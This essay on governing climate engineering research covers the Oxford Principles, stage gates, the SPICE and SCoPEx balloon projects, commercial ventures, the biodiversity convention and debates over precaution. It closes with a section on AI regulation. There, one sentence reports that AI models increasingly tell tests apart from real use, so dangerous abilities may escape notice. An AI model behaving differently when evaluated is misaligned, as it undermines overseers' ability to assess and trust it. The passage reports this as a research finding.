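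Under the second principle, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally" obtain their informed consent beforehand. The principle is meant to make decisions legitimate by giving the people they affect a say. A project that captures carbon dioxide and stores it within one country will probably need only national or local agreement, whereas releasing particles into the stratosphere will probably require global agreement.

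It is less clear who counts as affected. An experiment may change someone's weather, or it may only offend their belief that people should leave the sky alone. If people who are only offended count, the group to consult becomes much larger and harder to manage. The committee also asked whether affected people could veto a test. Rayner and colleagues replied that nobody can settle this in advance, because countries have different ideas of democracy and consent. Those differences explain why Britain and India might consult their citizens differently, but not what should happen when global agreement is needed and one country objects.

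The third principle, transparency, requires researchers to disclose their plans and publish all their results, including negative ones and those from computer models. One reason is that drug companies have sometimes withheld unfavourable trials. Rayner and colleagues also argue that informing people shows them respect, even when they have no say in the decision. They allow no exception for national security, though they recognise that hostile groups might misuse published research. They discuss an American biosecurity board that first wanted key details removed from two papers on a mutated bird flu virus, then supported publishing revised versions with the full methods. They conclude that anyone who wants to restrict publication should bear the burden of proof. This is hard to reconcile with allowing no security exceptions, because someone might meet that burden.

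The committee also wanted disclosure without exceptions. One of its witnesses, Jason Blackstock of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, had warned that secret SRM research would make other countries suspicious and might lead them to start their own secret programmes. But the Department of Energy and Climate Change kept exceptions for commercial rights, security and personal confidentiality, though it said they should be rare. The security exception is the most damaging because it allows secrecy where mistrust between countries is likely to be greatest.

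To keep assessment impartial, the fourth principle calls for a body independent of the researchers to assess the environmental, social and economic impacts of their work, including the danger of lock-in. Rayner and colleagues leave open whether assessors need only declare their interests or lay people should join them, which impacts count, and how much investigation is enough before research can proceed. To encourage honest criticism, they mention having a "blue team" develop a technique while a "red team" looks for its flaws.

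### Governance before deployment

Under the fifth principle, decisions about deployment should wait until "robust governance structures" are in place, and these structures should use existing rules and institutions wherever possible.

Rayner and colleagues say they do not presuppose that deployment will follow once the governance is ready, though the principle's wording might suggest it. The institutions must be able to decide for or against deployment. Taken literally, the principle also applies to a permanent ban, since that is a decision about deployment.

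The Oxford Principles describe what makes an institution accountable, though they do not define "robust". The institution must follow the second, third and fourth principles, people must be able to appeal against its decisions, and there must be a mechanism for compensating anyone whom deployment makes worse off. This compensation requirement narrows the first principle by ruling out the Kaldor-Hicks reading, under which the losers may never receive anything.

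Compensation would be difficult to organise. If the rains failed in a farming region two years after SRM began, and the region had had droughts before, someone would have to estimate how far SRM had made this one more likely or more severe. Britain's research councils told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it would sometimes be hard to trace climate effects to a particular intervention, and that research into how to do it was essential. Governments would do well to agree on a method before deployment, because afterwards each would know which method favoured its own claims.

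The preference for existing institutions suits some techniques better than others. The laws and bodies that already oversee scientific research may be enough for a technique whose effects stay within one country. If the effects cross borders, Rayner and colleagues think countries may need new treaties or reformed global institutions.

The principle also depends on distinguishing research from deployment, and they concede that this boundary is fuzzy. A test big enough and long enough to show whether a technique works might amount to deployment. People would probably blame it for any unusual weather at the time, such as severe floods in Pakistan. Governance therefore has to come before the largest tests too, or a government could start deploying SRM and call it research. The committee wanted an international framework for any test that affects the climate. The Department of Energy and Climate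 Change similarly extended the fifth principle to large-scale field research, especially where the effects might cross borders.

The principle has no exception for emergencies, although the memorandum's preamble envisages using climate engineering when "urgent action" is needed to prevent catastrophe. A government facing such an emergency before the institutions existed would have to wait or break the rule. This is a good reason to build the institutions early, and the committee wanted work on regulation to start before severe climate change was under way.

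### From computer model to field trial

Rayner and colleagues propose putting the principles into practice through research protocols and stage gates. A stage gate is a point where a project stops until a body with the power to refuse approves it to continue. Before each stage, the researchers write a protocol explaining how they will satisfy each of the five principles, and a competent third party reviews it. The table combines the reviewers that Rayner and colleagues suggest with the rules that the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee proposed for SRM.

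| Stage | Suggested reviewer | Committee's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Computer model | University ethics committee | A code of practice, with no international regulation |
| Small outdoor experiment | Public funder or independent panel | Permitted if it follows internationally agreed principles, has negligible or predictable environmental effects, and has no effects across borders |
| Trial that affects the climate | Panel that includes all potentially affected countries | Permitted only under an international framework |

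A hypothetical British team wants to know whether mineral particles released in the stratosphere would cool the planet evenly, and it starts with a computer model. In its protocol, the team says it will use public money, announce its plans and publish whatever it finds. The university's ethics committee approves the model because it affects nobody physically. The results show the cooling the team hoped for, but also weaker summer rains in South Asia, and the team has to publish both.

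The team then builds a spraying device in the laboratory. A company offers to pay for the work in return for exclusive rights to the device. The reviewers reject the offer under the first principle, and the team finds another funder.

Next, the team wants to release a kilogram of particles from a balloon. An independent panel finds that the physical risk is tiny, but withholds approval until the team consults people near the launch site and explains what results would end the project. Blackstock argued that countries must first agree on what counts as a "demonstrably negligible" risk, so the panel may not be able to settle the question of risk alone.

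Finally, the team proposes to spray particles over a large region for several years and measure the change in temperature. The reviewers must now include representatives of every country the trial might affect, including those where the model predicted less rain. They consider who would pay for damage and whether the trial could be reversed. Because a trial of this size may amount to deployment, the fifth principle also applies. If no institution can make the decision, hear appeals and award compensation, the project stops here, however promising its results.

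A public funder can use a stage gate to stop a project it pays for, but a privately funded team in another country may never face a review. Rayner and colleagues accept that voluntary rules are inadequate for large field tests, though they think a law on computer simulations would be excessive. They expect the protocols to begin as codes of conduct among researchers and funders, and other institutions to make them law where necessary. The British SPICE project had gone through a stage gate before they published this proposal.

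### The charge of abstraction

In 2012 an editorial in *Nature* criticised the principles for not telling researchers specifically what to do. Rayner and colleagues replied that a short code could not give specific instructions for techniques as different as carbon capture and stratospheric particles. The law also relies on general principles. No rule can list in advance everything that would make a doctor negligent, but most people would be alarmed if there were no principle against negligence.

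Rayner and colleagues also compare their code with the Belmont Principles of 1979, which guide American medical research on human subjects. The three Belmont Principles are respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. They are as abstract as the Oxford Principles, and according to Rayner and colleagues the US government never formally adopted them, yet the boards that approve medical studies regularly refer to them.

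The comparison answers the complaint about wording well, and Gardiner and Fragnière agree that abstract principles can be useful. But the Belmont Principles work because review boards apply them to particular studies and can refuse permission. The Oxford Principles would need similar bodies, including some with authority across borders. Consent also differs, because people cannot opt out of living under an altered stratosphere the way a patient can decline to join a drug trial. Rayner and colleagues themselves call the analogy partial.

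### Does research lead to deployment?

The principles are neutral about deployment but start from the assumption that some research should take place. The Oxford Geoengineering Programme, which ran from 2010 to 2022, took the same position, advocating research but not use, according to the Oxford Martin School. Others wanted to restrict research. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee to draw a line "at the lab door", and King wanted a temporary ban on SRM, including small experiments. The committee replied that a ban would take time to negotiate, would delay a possible fallback if emissions cuts failed, and might drive experiments into secrecy.

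In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that research on solar radiation management (SRM) could lead to deployment even when better options exist, though she does not call for a moratorium. The first programme to receive funding makes it harder for rivals to start, improves with experience they lack, and becomes familiar to people. Each national programme also gives other countries a reason to speed up their own. Stopping SRM suddenly after deployment would be dangerous, because the warming it had masked would return within years instead of decades.

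McKinnon therefore wants the rules for research to include continuous monitoring for signs of lock-in and a power to slow projects or shut them down. She would exempt no kind of research in advance, not even computer modelling. Supporters of SRM research often describe it as a precaution against climate change, but McKinnon replies that research which may itself lead to catastrophe counts as a precaution only if there is a way to stop it.

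McKinnon's argument conflicts with the claim, in the preamble to the 2009 memorandum, that avoiding research would not make deployment less likely. Neither source proves its position. She acknowledges that whether the conditions for lock-in are building up is an empirical question that is far from settled. She also assumes that any research programme must eventually test SRM by deploying it worldwide, but researchers can end a programme when modelling shows that the technique doesn't work.

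McKinnon associates the Oxford Principles with self-regulation by scientists, which she considers inadequate. Her criticism is only partly fair, because Rayner and colleagues expect legal regulation of the larger tests, the fourth principle mentions lock-in, and a review body can refuse to let a project continue. But stage gates apply to one project at a time, whereas lock-in can build up across many. Twenty studies could each pass their reviews and together create an industry that depends on SRM going ahead. Someone would have to monitor the whole field, and the principles do not assign anyone this task.

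She also doubts that governments should build on existing institutions, because hardly any of them adequately protect future people. New ones could be designed to protect them, but they would probably take longer to set up, and the fifth principle is useful only if the institutions are ready in time.

### The Tollgate Principles

Gardiner and Fragnière consider the Oxford Principles too concerned with procedure and too little with justice, respect and legitimacy. In 2018 they proposed the Tollgate Principles instead. The name partly reflects their view that any ethically defensible policy must meet these principles. Their discussion focuses on spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere.

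Every government could agree to such a programme after open research, public hearings and an independent assessment, and the programme could commit people to continuing it for the next two centuries. The procedures would have been followed, but the people who will bear most of the burden would have had no part in them. Rayner and colleagues say that the first principle requires "appropriate consideration for future generations", but not how much consideration is appropriate. Gardiner and Fragnière are therefore largely right that the principles emphasise procedure.

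Under the first two Tollgate Principles, climate engineering should be governed on behalf of a "global, intergenerational and ecological public", which includes future people and nature. Wallimann-Helmer (2018) objects in *Caution in Defining the Public for Legitimate Geoengineering Governance* that different techniques affect different groups. Painting roofs white, for example, does not affect the same people as spraying particles into the stratosphere. He adds that future people and animals cannot choose their representatives or hold them to account, as democratic representation requires. His first objection matters only if the Tollgate Principles are extended beyond sulphate particles. The second is a real difficulty, but it does not show that leaving future people unrepresented would make a decision more legitimate.

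In *Beware the Toll dodgers*, Gardiner and Obst (2026) answer several critics. They accept that the Tollgate Principles are not the final word, but warn against dismissing ethical principles. The American Geophysical Union's ethical framework for research also draws on the Tollgate Principles, according to *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research*.

### What the principles leave out

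The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee considered adding the precautionary principle to the five Oxford Principles but decided against it. It thought the five already "contain a precautionary approach", and it feared that making precaution predominant would halt research in countries that follow the rules while research elsewhere escaped scrutiny. The first reason is only partly convincing. An independent assessment can reveal possible harms before a decision, but the principles contain no rule for what to do if the evidence remains uncertain.

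The principles also set no threshold of acceptable risk. Suppose an assessment finds a 5% chance that a field trial will seriously weaken a monsoon. One panel could approve the trial and another could refuse it while both followed all five principles. A short code can reasonably omit a threshold, since a single figure is unlikely to suit every technique. But without one, the outcome depends heavily on who sits on the panel and whether one country can block a decision, and the principles don't specify either.

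A government or company that ignores the principles faces no penalty. The principles also do not require countries to cut their emissions before using SRM, although the memorandum's preamble calls such cuts fundamentally important.

A government that started SRM would need a safe way to end it. Rayner and colleagues describe the danger of stopping suddenly and want reviewers to consider at every stage gate whether a project can be reversed. But the principles themselves do not require a workable plan for ending SRM before it starts.

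## Did the Oxford Principles shape what happened in climate engineering?

Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, a history of attempts to govern the field, find that nearly all later expert assessments repeat the Oxford Principles. But a committee can cite a principle without anyone behaving differently, and Jinnah and Dove don't try to measure how much such documents changed what people did. Cases in which somebody wanted to send equipment or particles into the sky are better evidence of the principles' influence.

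### The SPICE balloon

In 2010 several of Britain's research councils, which distribute public money for science, held a workshop to develop ideas for climate engineering research. One result was the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, researchers from four universities wanted to find out how well particles other than sulphates reflect sunlight, test a way of delivering particles to the stratosphere, and model the effects of larger releases.

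Only the delivery system required outdoor work. The team planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a kilometre-long hose hung from a tethered balloon (Cressey, 2012, *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*). The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose would behave, and the water could not have cooled the climate.

The research councils withheld the money for this test until the team had passed a stage gate. An independent panel of natural and social scientists, with one member from a non-governmental organisation, advised the councils, which made the decision. The team had to satisfy five criteria:

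1. It had identified the risks and could manage them.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained the project clearly to the public.
4. It had thought through how people might later use the technology, and with what effects.
5. It had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied with safety and compliance but wanted more work on the other three criteria. The councils postponed the test, which had been due that October. *U.K. geoengineering tests delayed until spring* (2011), published by the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, described the test, a hose spraying water, as "expected to be environmentally benign". The project leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, had told journalists that the team understood why people found climate engineering alarming and was committed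 to openness.

Before SPICE began, two of its members had applied for a patent related to the hose system, according to SRM360, though Jinnah and Dove mention only one. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project* reports that Watson said the project team learned the details a year into the project, and that they caused him and many colleagues "significant discomfort". He cancelled the test in May 2012, both because of the patent application and because countries had not agreed on any rules for SRM research. He added that efforts were under way to make clear that the application was not for commercial purposes. Nearly all the rest of the project went ahead.

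The Oxford Principles influenced the five criteria less than one might expect. Jinnah and Dove trace the criteria to a framework for "responsible innovation" that social scientists were then developing. That framework overlaps with the principles on public participation and openness, but none of the five criteria covered ownership of the technology. The first Oxford Principle concerns private control, and the five academics behind it had specifically warned Parliament about patents. A protocol written under their principles would probably have revealed the patent application before anyone set a launch date.

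Rayner and colleagues, who wrote the principles and recommend stage gates as the way to apply them, claim that the stage gate worked well. There is a fair case for this. The councils delayed a physically harmless test because the team had not consulted enough people, which an ordinary safety review would not have done. The delay also mattered because details of the patent emerged at about the time the balloon was first supposed to fly.

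But the panel never had to refuse anything, because Watson cancelled the test himself. Campaign groups had also put the project under heavy pressure, and people still dispute how much each reason counted. SPICE is good evidence that a public funder can slow down a project it pays for, but only weak evidence that reviewers would turn one down.

### Who could refuse the later projects?

Four later projects relied on quite different arrangements.

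| Project | Who reviewed it | Who could refuse it | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoPEx (Harvard University) | An outside advisory committee that Harvard appointed | Harvard, and the company due to launch the balloon | Its plans, the material and the committee's advice |
| Make Sunsets (US company) | Nobody independent before the first launches | Governments, once they found out | The gas it used, and the launches after they had happened |
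| ARIA (UK public funder) | ARIA, under its own internal arrangements | ARIA, and any authority whose permit a project needs | The funded projects, before the outdoor work |
| Stardust (US-Israeli company) | Advisers the company chose | Governments, as regulators or customers | Guiding principles, but not the particle as of spring 2026 |

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon to measure how it spread and reacted with the surrounding air. In 2021 the Harvard team wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew, and Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had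 talked to people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The objection was the one the second Oxford Principle addresses, and even a flight with no release provoked it. The committee also gave its hosts advice they did not want, which suggests it was independent. But Harvard had set it up voluntarily and could have ignored it. The launch company's decision was harder to bypass. Jinnah sat on the committee, so her history of the field is partly an account of her own work.

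Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. In 2022 its co-founder released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico, without asking anyone's permission and with no instruments to show whether the gas reached the stratosphere. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that the company had neither given notice nor obtained consent, and cited the precautionary principle and a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, where it has continued without government approval, according to *From moratorium to mandate*, a 2026 commentary from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

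Jinnah and Dove call the launches a "commercial deployment stunt". A few grams of gas have no effect on the climate, but the word "deployment" is reasonable because the company was selling cooling, not trying to learn anything. Rayner and colleagues worried about tests so large that they amount to deployment. This deployment was far smaller than most experiments, so a rule that applied only above a certain tonnage would not have covered it. Governments that want to put governance before deployment need to consider a release's purpose as well as its size.

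Mexico responded after the launches, with an announcement rather than a statute. The announcement still did more to stop one company in one place than any code of conduct had, because a national government has police and courts.

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government-sponsored funding body, is paying for five small outdoor experiments. According to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, published by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in July 2026, ARIA planned the experiments under its own internal governance. They must also comply with general environmental law, such as the permitting regulations for England and Wales, which were not written with solar radiation modification in mind.

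ARIA can stop an experiment from going ahead, as a stage gate requires, and it has published what it funds. Its weakness is that it both wants the research done and judges whether an experiment should go ahead. The councils that funded SPICE had the same conflict and dealt with it by putting an independent panel between themselves and the team. Outside advisers can do something similar for ARIA, provided they publish their advice and ARIA has to respond to it. The British government says it does not favour deploying SRM and has no plans to, but supports responsible research into the risks.

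Stardust Solutions is a harder case. It is developing patented technology to sell to governments, and in 2025 it raised $60 million, which CFG calls the largest venture round ever for a geoengineering company. POST puts all commercial and philanthropic funding for SRM research that year at just over $60 million. If that total includes Stardust's round, the company received most of the money. By comparison, the EU has spent less than €7 million in more than a decade on research explicitly about putting particles in the stratosphere.

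In 2024 Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate official, wrote governance recommendations for the company Stardust as its paid consultant. Stardust published its own guiding principles in April 2026. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations thought they sounded reassuring but had little substance. As of that spring, the company had not said what its particle was made of.

That secrecy conflicts directly with the third Oxford Principle, and nobody can independently assess a particle without knowing what it is. Exclusive patents conflict with the presumption against private control that Rayner and colleagues proposed. Stardust's backers might answer that a company has to protect its invention until it has filed its patents, and that its intended customers are governments, which can insist on full disclosure before they buy. The second point has some merit, but it means that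 the outside world may learn the facts only after a government has become interested in using the product.

In these cases, the principles had the most influence on projects controlled by public funders or a university, and hardly any on those controlled by a private company. POST observes that some outdoor projects have gone ahead under their own codes of conduct, while others stopped because of public opposition or conflicts of interest. An international platform for voluntary research governance is in preparation, but companies that do not want scrutiny can choose not to join.

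### The biodiversity decision of 2010

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in October 2010. *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), a partisan blog post, reprints it in full. Under the paragraph, countries should ensure that no climate engineering that may affect biodiversity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis" and they have appropriately considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The paragraph applies in the absence of "science based, global, transparent and effective" controls, and invokes the precautionary approach.

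It makes an exception for small-scale scientific studies. They must take place in a "controlled setting", serve a need for specific data, undergo a thorough assessment of their effects beforehand, and respect the duty not to damage other countries' environments.

The text therefore combines precaution with governance before deployment, but it doesn't make clear how the two fit together. Climate engineering must wait for scientific evidence, and the rule applies while adequate controls are missing. One lawyer could argue that the paragraph would no longer apply once countries had set up the controls, even if the science were still poor, while another could argue that both the evidence and the controls are necessary. The exception is also unclear, because a laboratory is plainly a controlled setting but a balloon that releases a kilogram of dust into the open air may not be.

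The force of paragraph 8 is disputed, partly because it only invites governments to "consider" the guidance that follows, according to their national circumstances. The stronger word "ensure" comes after that invitation. Decisions of this kind do not normally bind countries the way a treaty does, and the United States, where Make Sunsets launches its balloons, is not a party to the convention.

Campaigners against climate engineering read the decision more strongly. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) calls it a "moratorium" without qualification, while the Third World Network (TWN) prefers "de facto moratorium". Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, reads it more mildly, as discouraging large-scale use. Hassan works for the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, a non-profit where Dove is a research fellow.

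Countries' behaviour supports the milder reading. A later decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate related geoengineering*, notes that very few parties responded when invited to describe what they had done under paragraph 8(w). If governments had regarded the paragraph as a binding ban, more would presumably have had something to report. Yet Mexico relied on it when it acted against Make Sunsets, so the paragraph can still help a government that already wants to act. "De facto moratorium" fairly describes its political effect, but it is not an enforceable prohibition.

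When the parties returned to the subject at their 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, Pacific small island states wanted to mention the effects of climate engineering on biodiversity and Indigenous peoples. The parties dropped a passage on those effects from the preamble after Saudi Arabia objected, but they reaffirmed the 2010 text by consensus. According to ETC Group, they also went further, because decision 16/22 urges parties to ensure that they implement the 2010 text. "Urges" is stronger than "invites", but it is still not an order.

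A CBD negotiating draft for the next conference, held in Yerevan in October 2026, would have reaffirmed both the 2010 and 2024 paragraphs. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts there, and the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) counts nearly 50 decisions. The draft shows what negotiators proposed on climate engineering, but not what they finally adopted. Even if they adopted it, reaffirming the earlier paragraphs would leave their ambiguities in place.

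### Stronger rules that have not arrived

A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty that regulates the dumping of waste at sea, would have legal force if enough countries accepted it. It would require countries to forbid listed kinds of marine climate engineering unless they had issued a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which means adding nutrients such as iron so that plankton will grow and absorb carbon dioxide. A country could permit this only for legitimate scientific research, after an assessment.

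The amendment takes effect once two thirds of the protocol's parties have accepted it. More than ten years after its adoption, only a handful had done so. In 2022 the parties put marine cloud brightening, which sprays sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter, among several techniques they might consider adding. The protocol is the most promising existing model for a binding permit system, but even with the amendment in force, it would not cover the kind of SRM that worries people most, in which aircraft release particles in the stratosphere.

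Governments have also failed to agree at the United Nations Environment Assembly, which sets the agenda of the UN's environment programme. Jinnah and Dove list negotiations there in 2019 and 2024. Switzerland led both attempts and withdrew both drafts. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of climate engineering and its governance, which the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed. In 2024 it proposed a group of experts, but African countries wanted a commitment to non-use instead. The first attempt failed because some governments resisted scrutiny of the technology, and the second because others feared that scrutiny would make it respectable.

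Scientific societies have kept writing principles. In 2024, the American Geophysical Union published an ethical framework for climate intervention research. It calls for responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and informed governance, most of which resemble ideas in the Oxford Principles. Like those principles, it depends on funders, universities and journals to apply it. In 2026, POST's contributors were still worried that no dedicated, binding international framework governed SRM research, and some said the lack of an institution that could enforce one was a major obstacle.

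The European Union has moved a little further. In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment, together with responsible research and a global system of governance. CFG reports that on 21 April 2026 the EU's foreign ministers, meeting as the Council, called for full application of the precautionary principle and committed themselves to discussing international governance, including governance of research. People sometimes describe the ministers' statement as a call for a moratorium, which goes further than CFG's account. The statement supports the advisers' approach, but it is a political position and does not create a ban that a company could break.

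### Precaution as non-use

Nearly everyone in this argument appeals to precaution, but they use it to support three different policies. The first is a lasting commitment not to develop or use SRM. In 2022 a group of academics proposed an international non-use agreement, under which governments would refuse to fund the technology's development, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents and never deploy it. African environment ministers called for non-use in 2023, and CFG counts three such calls by African states since 2023. Pacific island nations have made similar calls.

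The most developed legal argument against SRM appeared in *Earth System Governance* in November 2026. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises it. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar, and her co-authors start from the premise that precaution is now part of the diligence that states owe under international law. Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They argue that the restraint on SRM would never end because nobody can obtain that evidence safely: a programme large enough to provide it would impose the risks it was meant to measure. They would prohibit SRM development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but still allow ordinary research on the atmosphere and climate.

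The physical scale of the experiments supports their argument. According to POST, small outdoor experiments release between a kilogram and a tonne of material, and intermediate ones release up to 1,000 tonnes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Even the largest intermediate test would release about 15,000 times less material. It could show how particles clump together or react with ozone, but not how they would affect the Indian monsoon.

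The group also finds four misconceptions in earlier assessments: that more research can settle disagreements that are really political, that precaution justifies experiments, that anyone who wants restrictions is trying to silence debate, and that taking part in discussions about research amounts to having the power to decide. The group's last point is a good criticism of the second Oxford Principle, under which people affected by a project take part in decisions but may have no veto.

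SRM would also leave the causes of warming untouched, and carbon dioxide would continue to acidify the oceans. It could weaken efforts to cut emissions, and stopping it suddenly could be dangerous. If one thinks governments are likely to misuse a technology and unlikely ever to agree on who controls it, it is rational to promise to leave it alone as a guard against future temptation.

No court has ruled that precaution prohibits SRM, and the step from diligence to permanent non-use is the authors' own interpretation. The International Court of Justice called only for prudence and caution. Aarti Gupta, one of the authors, also helped write the 2022 non-use proposal, so the legal analysis supports a policy she already favoured. Her involvement is no reason to dismiss the analysis, but it is an argument by advocates rather than a neutral statement of the law.

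In paragraph 8(w), the parties to the biodiversity convention applied the precautionary approach to climate engineering but still allowed for small studies. That may have been unwise, but they evidently did not think precaution ruled out every outdoor experiment.

A second reply is that small studies and computer models can give a government strong reasons to reject SRM, even though they can't prove it safe. If a laboratory finds that a proposed particle destroys ozone, a government can reject that particle without large-scale spraying. Volcanic eruptions also provide evidence without any experiment, although a single eruption is a poor guide to decades of continuous spraying. The non-use argument is right that some doubts would remain until deployment, but researchers can still learn useful things before then.

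### A moratorium with research

The second policy would suspend deployment and continue research. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) defends it, as did the Commission's scientific advisers. CFG studies SRM governance with the University of Leeds and the OECD, so it has an interest in more work on the subject, though it does not sell the technology.

The Centre's commentary appeared about six months before the Amsterdam article and answers many of its arguments. The Centre accepts that using SRM now would be unacceptable and that it cannot replace cuts in emissions. But it argues that companies are already developing the technology, and a European promise to stop studying it would not stop them. Governments would then have to rely on the companies' own claims about safety. The EU also cannot currently detect whether another state is testing these techniques. Later leaders may have to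 choose between the dangers of intervening and those of unchecked warming, and they would choose badly without publicly funded research.

The best argument against non-use is that even someone who hopes nobody ever deploys SRM needs to understand it. An inspector needs to know what a stratospheric spraying programme looks like, and a government that wants to oppose another country's plans needs its own estimate of the harm.

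The weak point is the line between studying a technology and building it. Monitoring the stratosphere, modelling rainfall and examining a company's particle all help governments judge SRM, while designing a better spray nozzle mainly helps someone deploy it. Public programmes can do both under the name of research, but McKinnon's warning about lock-in applies mainly to work that helps deployment. A moratorium would be more convincing if its supporters said which kinds of research it covered, under what conditions governments would lift it, and who would decide.

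### Research as a precaution against warming

In the third interpretation, climate change itself is the threat that calls for precaution. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, made SRM research respectable in 2006 by arguing for more of it after what he called "grossly unsuccessful attempts" to reduce emissions. He did so because he thought emissions cuts might not come, not because he preferred SRM to them.

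The facts he relied on have become worse. POST reports that the world had warmed by 1.4°C by 2025 and that warming would reach about 2°C by 2050 at current emissions. The climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 ended without agreement on its main decision, and the failed draft acknowledged that peak warming would probably exceed 1.5°C within a few years. POST also cites research suggesting that some forms of SRM could reduce climate risk globally if used alongside other policies, though they might increase it in some regions.

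Advocates can argue that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration supports SRM research. Warming threatens serious and partly irreversible damage, research is cheap, and doubts about whether SRM would work are among the uncertainties that should not delay studying it. If an ice sheet were close to collapse and faster emissions cuts could no longer save it, a government that had refused to study the only quick way to cool the planet would struggle to defend its caution. This research takes years, so it would have to begin before such an emergency.

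This approach differs from a moratorium with research in what the research is for. Under a moratorium, scientists try to find out whether SRM should ever be an option. Here they try to ensure that it will be one, through engineering, larger field trials and eventually a system ready to use. The argument is strong as a case for finding out more, but much weaker as a case for readiness, because the danger of lock-in is greatest at that stage.

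It also counts only one of the two dangers unless its defenders compare the risks of SRM with those of the warming it would offset. Opponents already suspect that this comparison will not be honest. The Hands Off Mother Earth Alliance grew out of the same opposition that SPICE faced. At Antalya, it complained of attempts to make climate engineering acceptable as a way of managing a temporary rise above 1.5°C. The Global Justice Ecology Project published the alliance's statement in *COP31 Slammed for Putting Risky and Dangerous Technologies Over Real Climate Action* (2026).

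A proposal to release one kilogram of dust from a balloon would be rejected under non-use, go to reviewers under a moratorium that allows research, and receive public money if research is treated as a precaution against warming. The Oxford Principles assume that some research should take place, so they are compatible with the second and third positions but hard to reconcile with the first. Supporters of non-use and supporters of a moratorium would both reject a proposal to start cooling the planet in 2027. So would anyone who took the fifth principle seriously, because no institution yet exists that could make the decision, hear appeals and compensate those who lose out.

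## Should AI lawmakers wait for evidence of harm?

Large-scale SRM has not begun, but almost a billion people already use AI. AI lawmakers therefore argue mostly about how much evidence of danger they need before writing rules for the next model.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations. Collingridge had described much the same problem, but he worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues point out that bad rules can too.

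The dilemma is much worse for some dangers than for others. Evidence of harm from AI-generated media is strong, but evidence on risks that depend on future abilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Waiting may not make such results clearer. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

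### The case for evidence first

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made an early case against precaution in AI for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Their report, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), proposes an "innovation principle" instead. They argue that governments should encourage innovations, since the vast majority are beneficial and pose little risk, and fix specific problems if they occur. When ITIF announced the report, it complained that some policies focused too much on hypothetical worst cases (ITIF, 2019).

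Castro and McLaughlin attack a strong version of the precautionary principle. Digital Watch's *Policy-makers should embrace AI innovation instead of over-regulating it, report says* summarises it as the idea that governments should limit new technologies until someone proves them safe. Few laws go that far. Castro and McLaughlin's alternative, like More's proactionary principle, suits problems that people can notice and repair, such as a chatbot that misquotes an airline's refund policy, but not catastrophes. Lawmakers can learn little about harmful innovations from the fact that most innovations are harmless.

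In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues take a more moderate position. They argue that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, for example, the marginal risk depends on how much it helps someone who already has a search engine.

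Bommasani and colleagues also recommend more transparency from developers, monitoring after release and an early-warning system for dangerous abilities. They propose a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does. But they don't say which policies count as "highly committal", so an opponent of almost any bill could claim that it needs more evidence.

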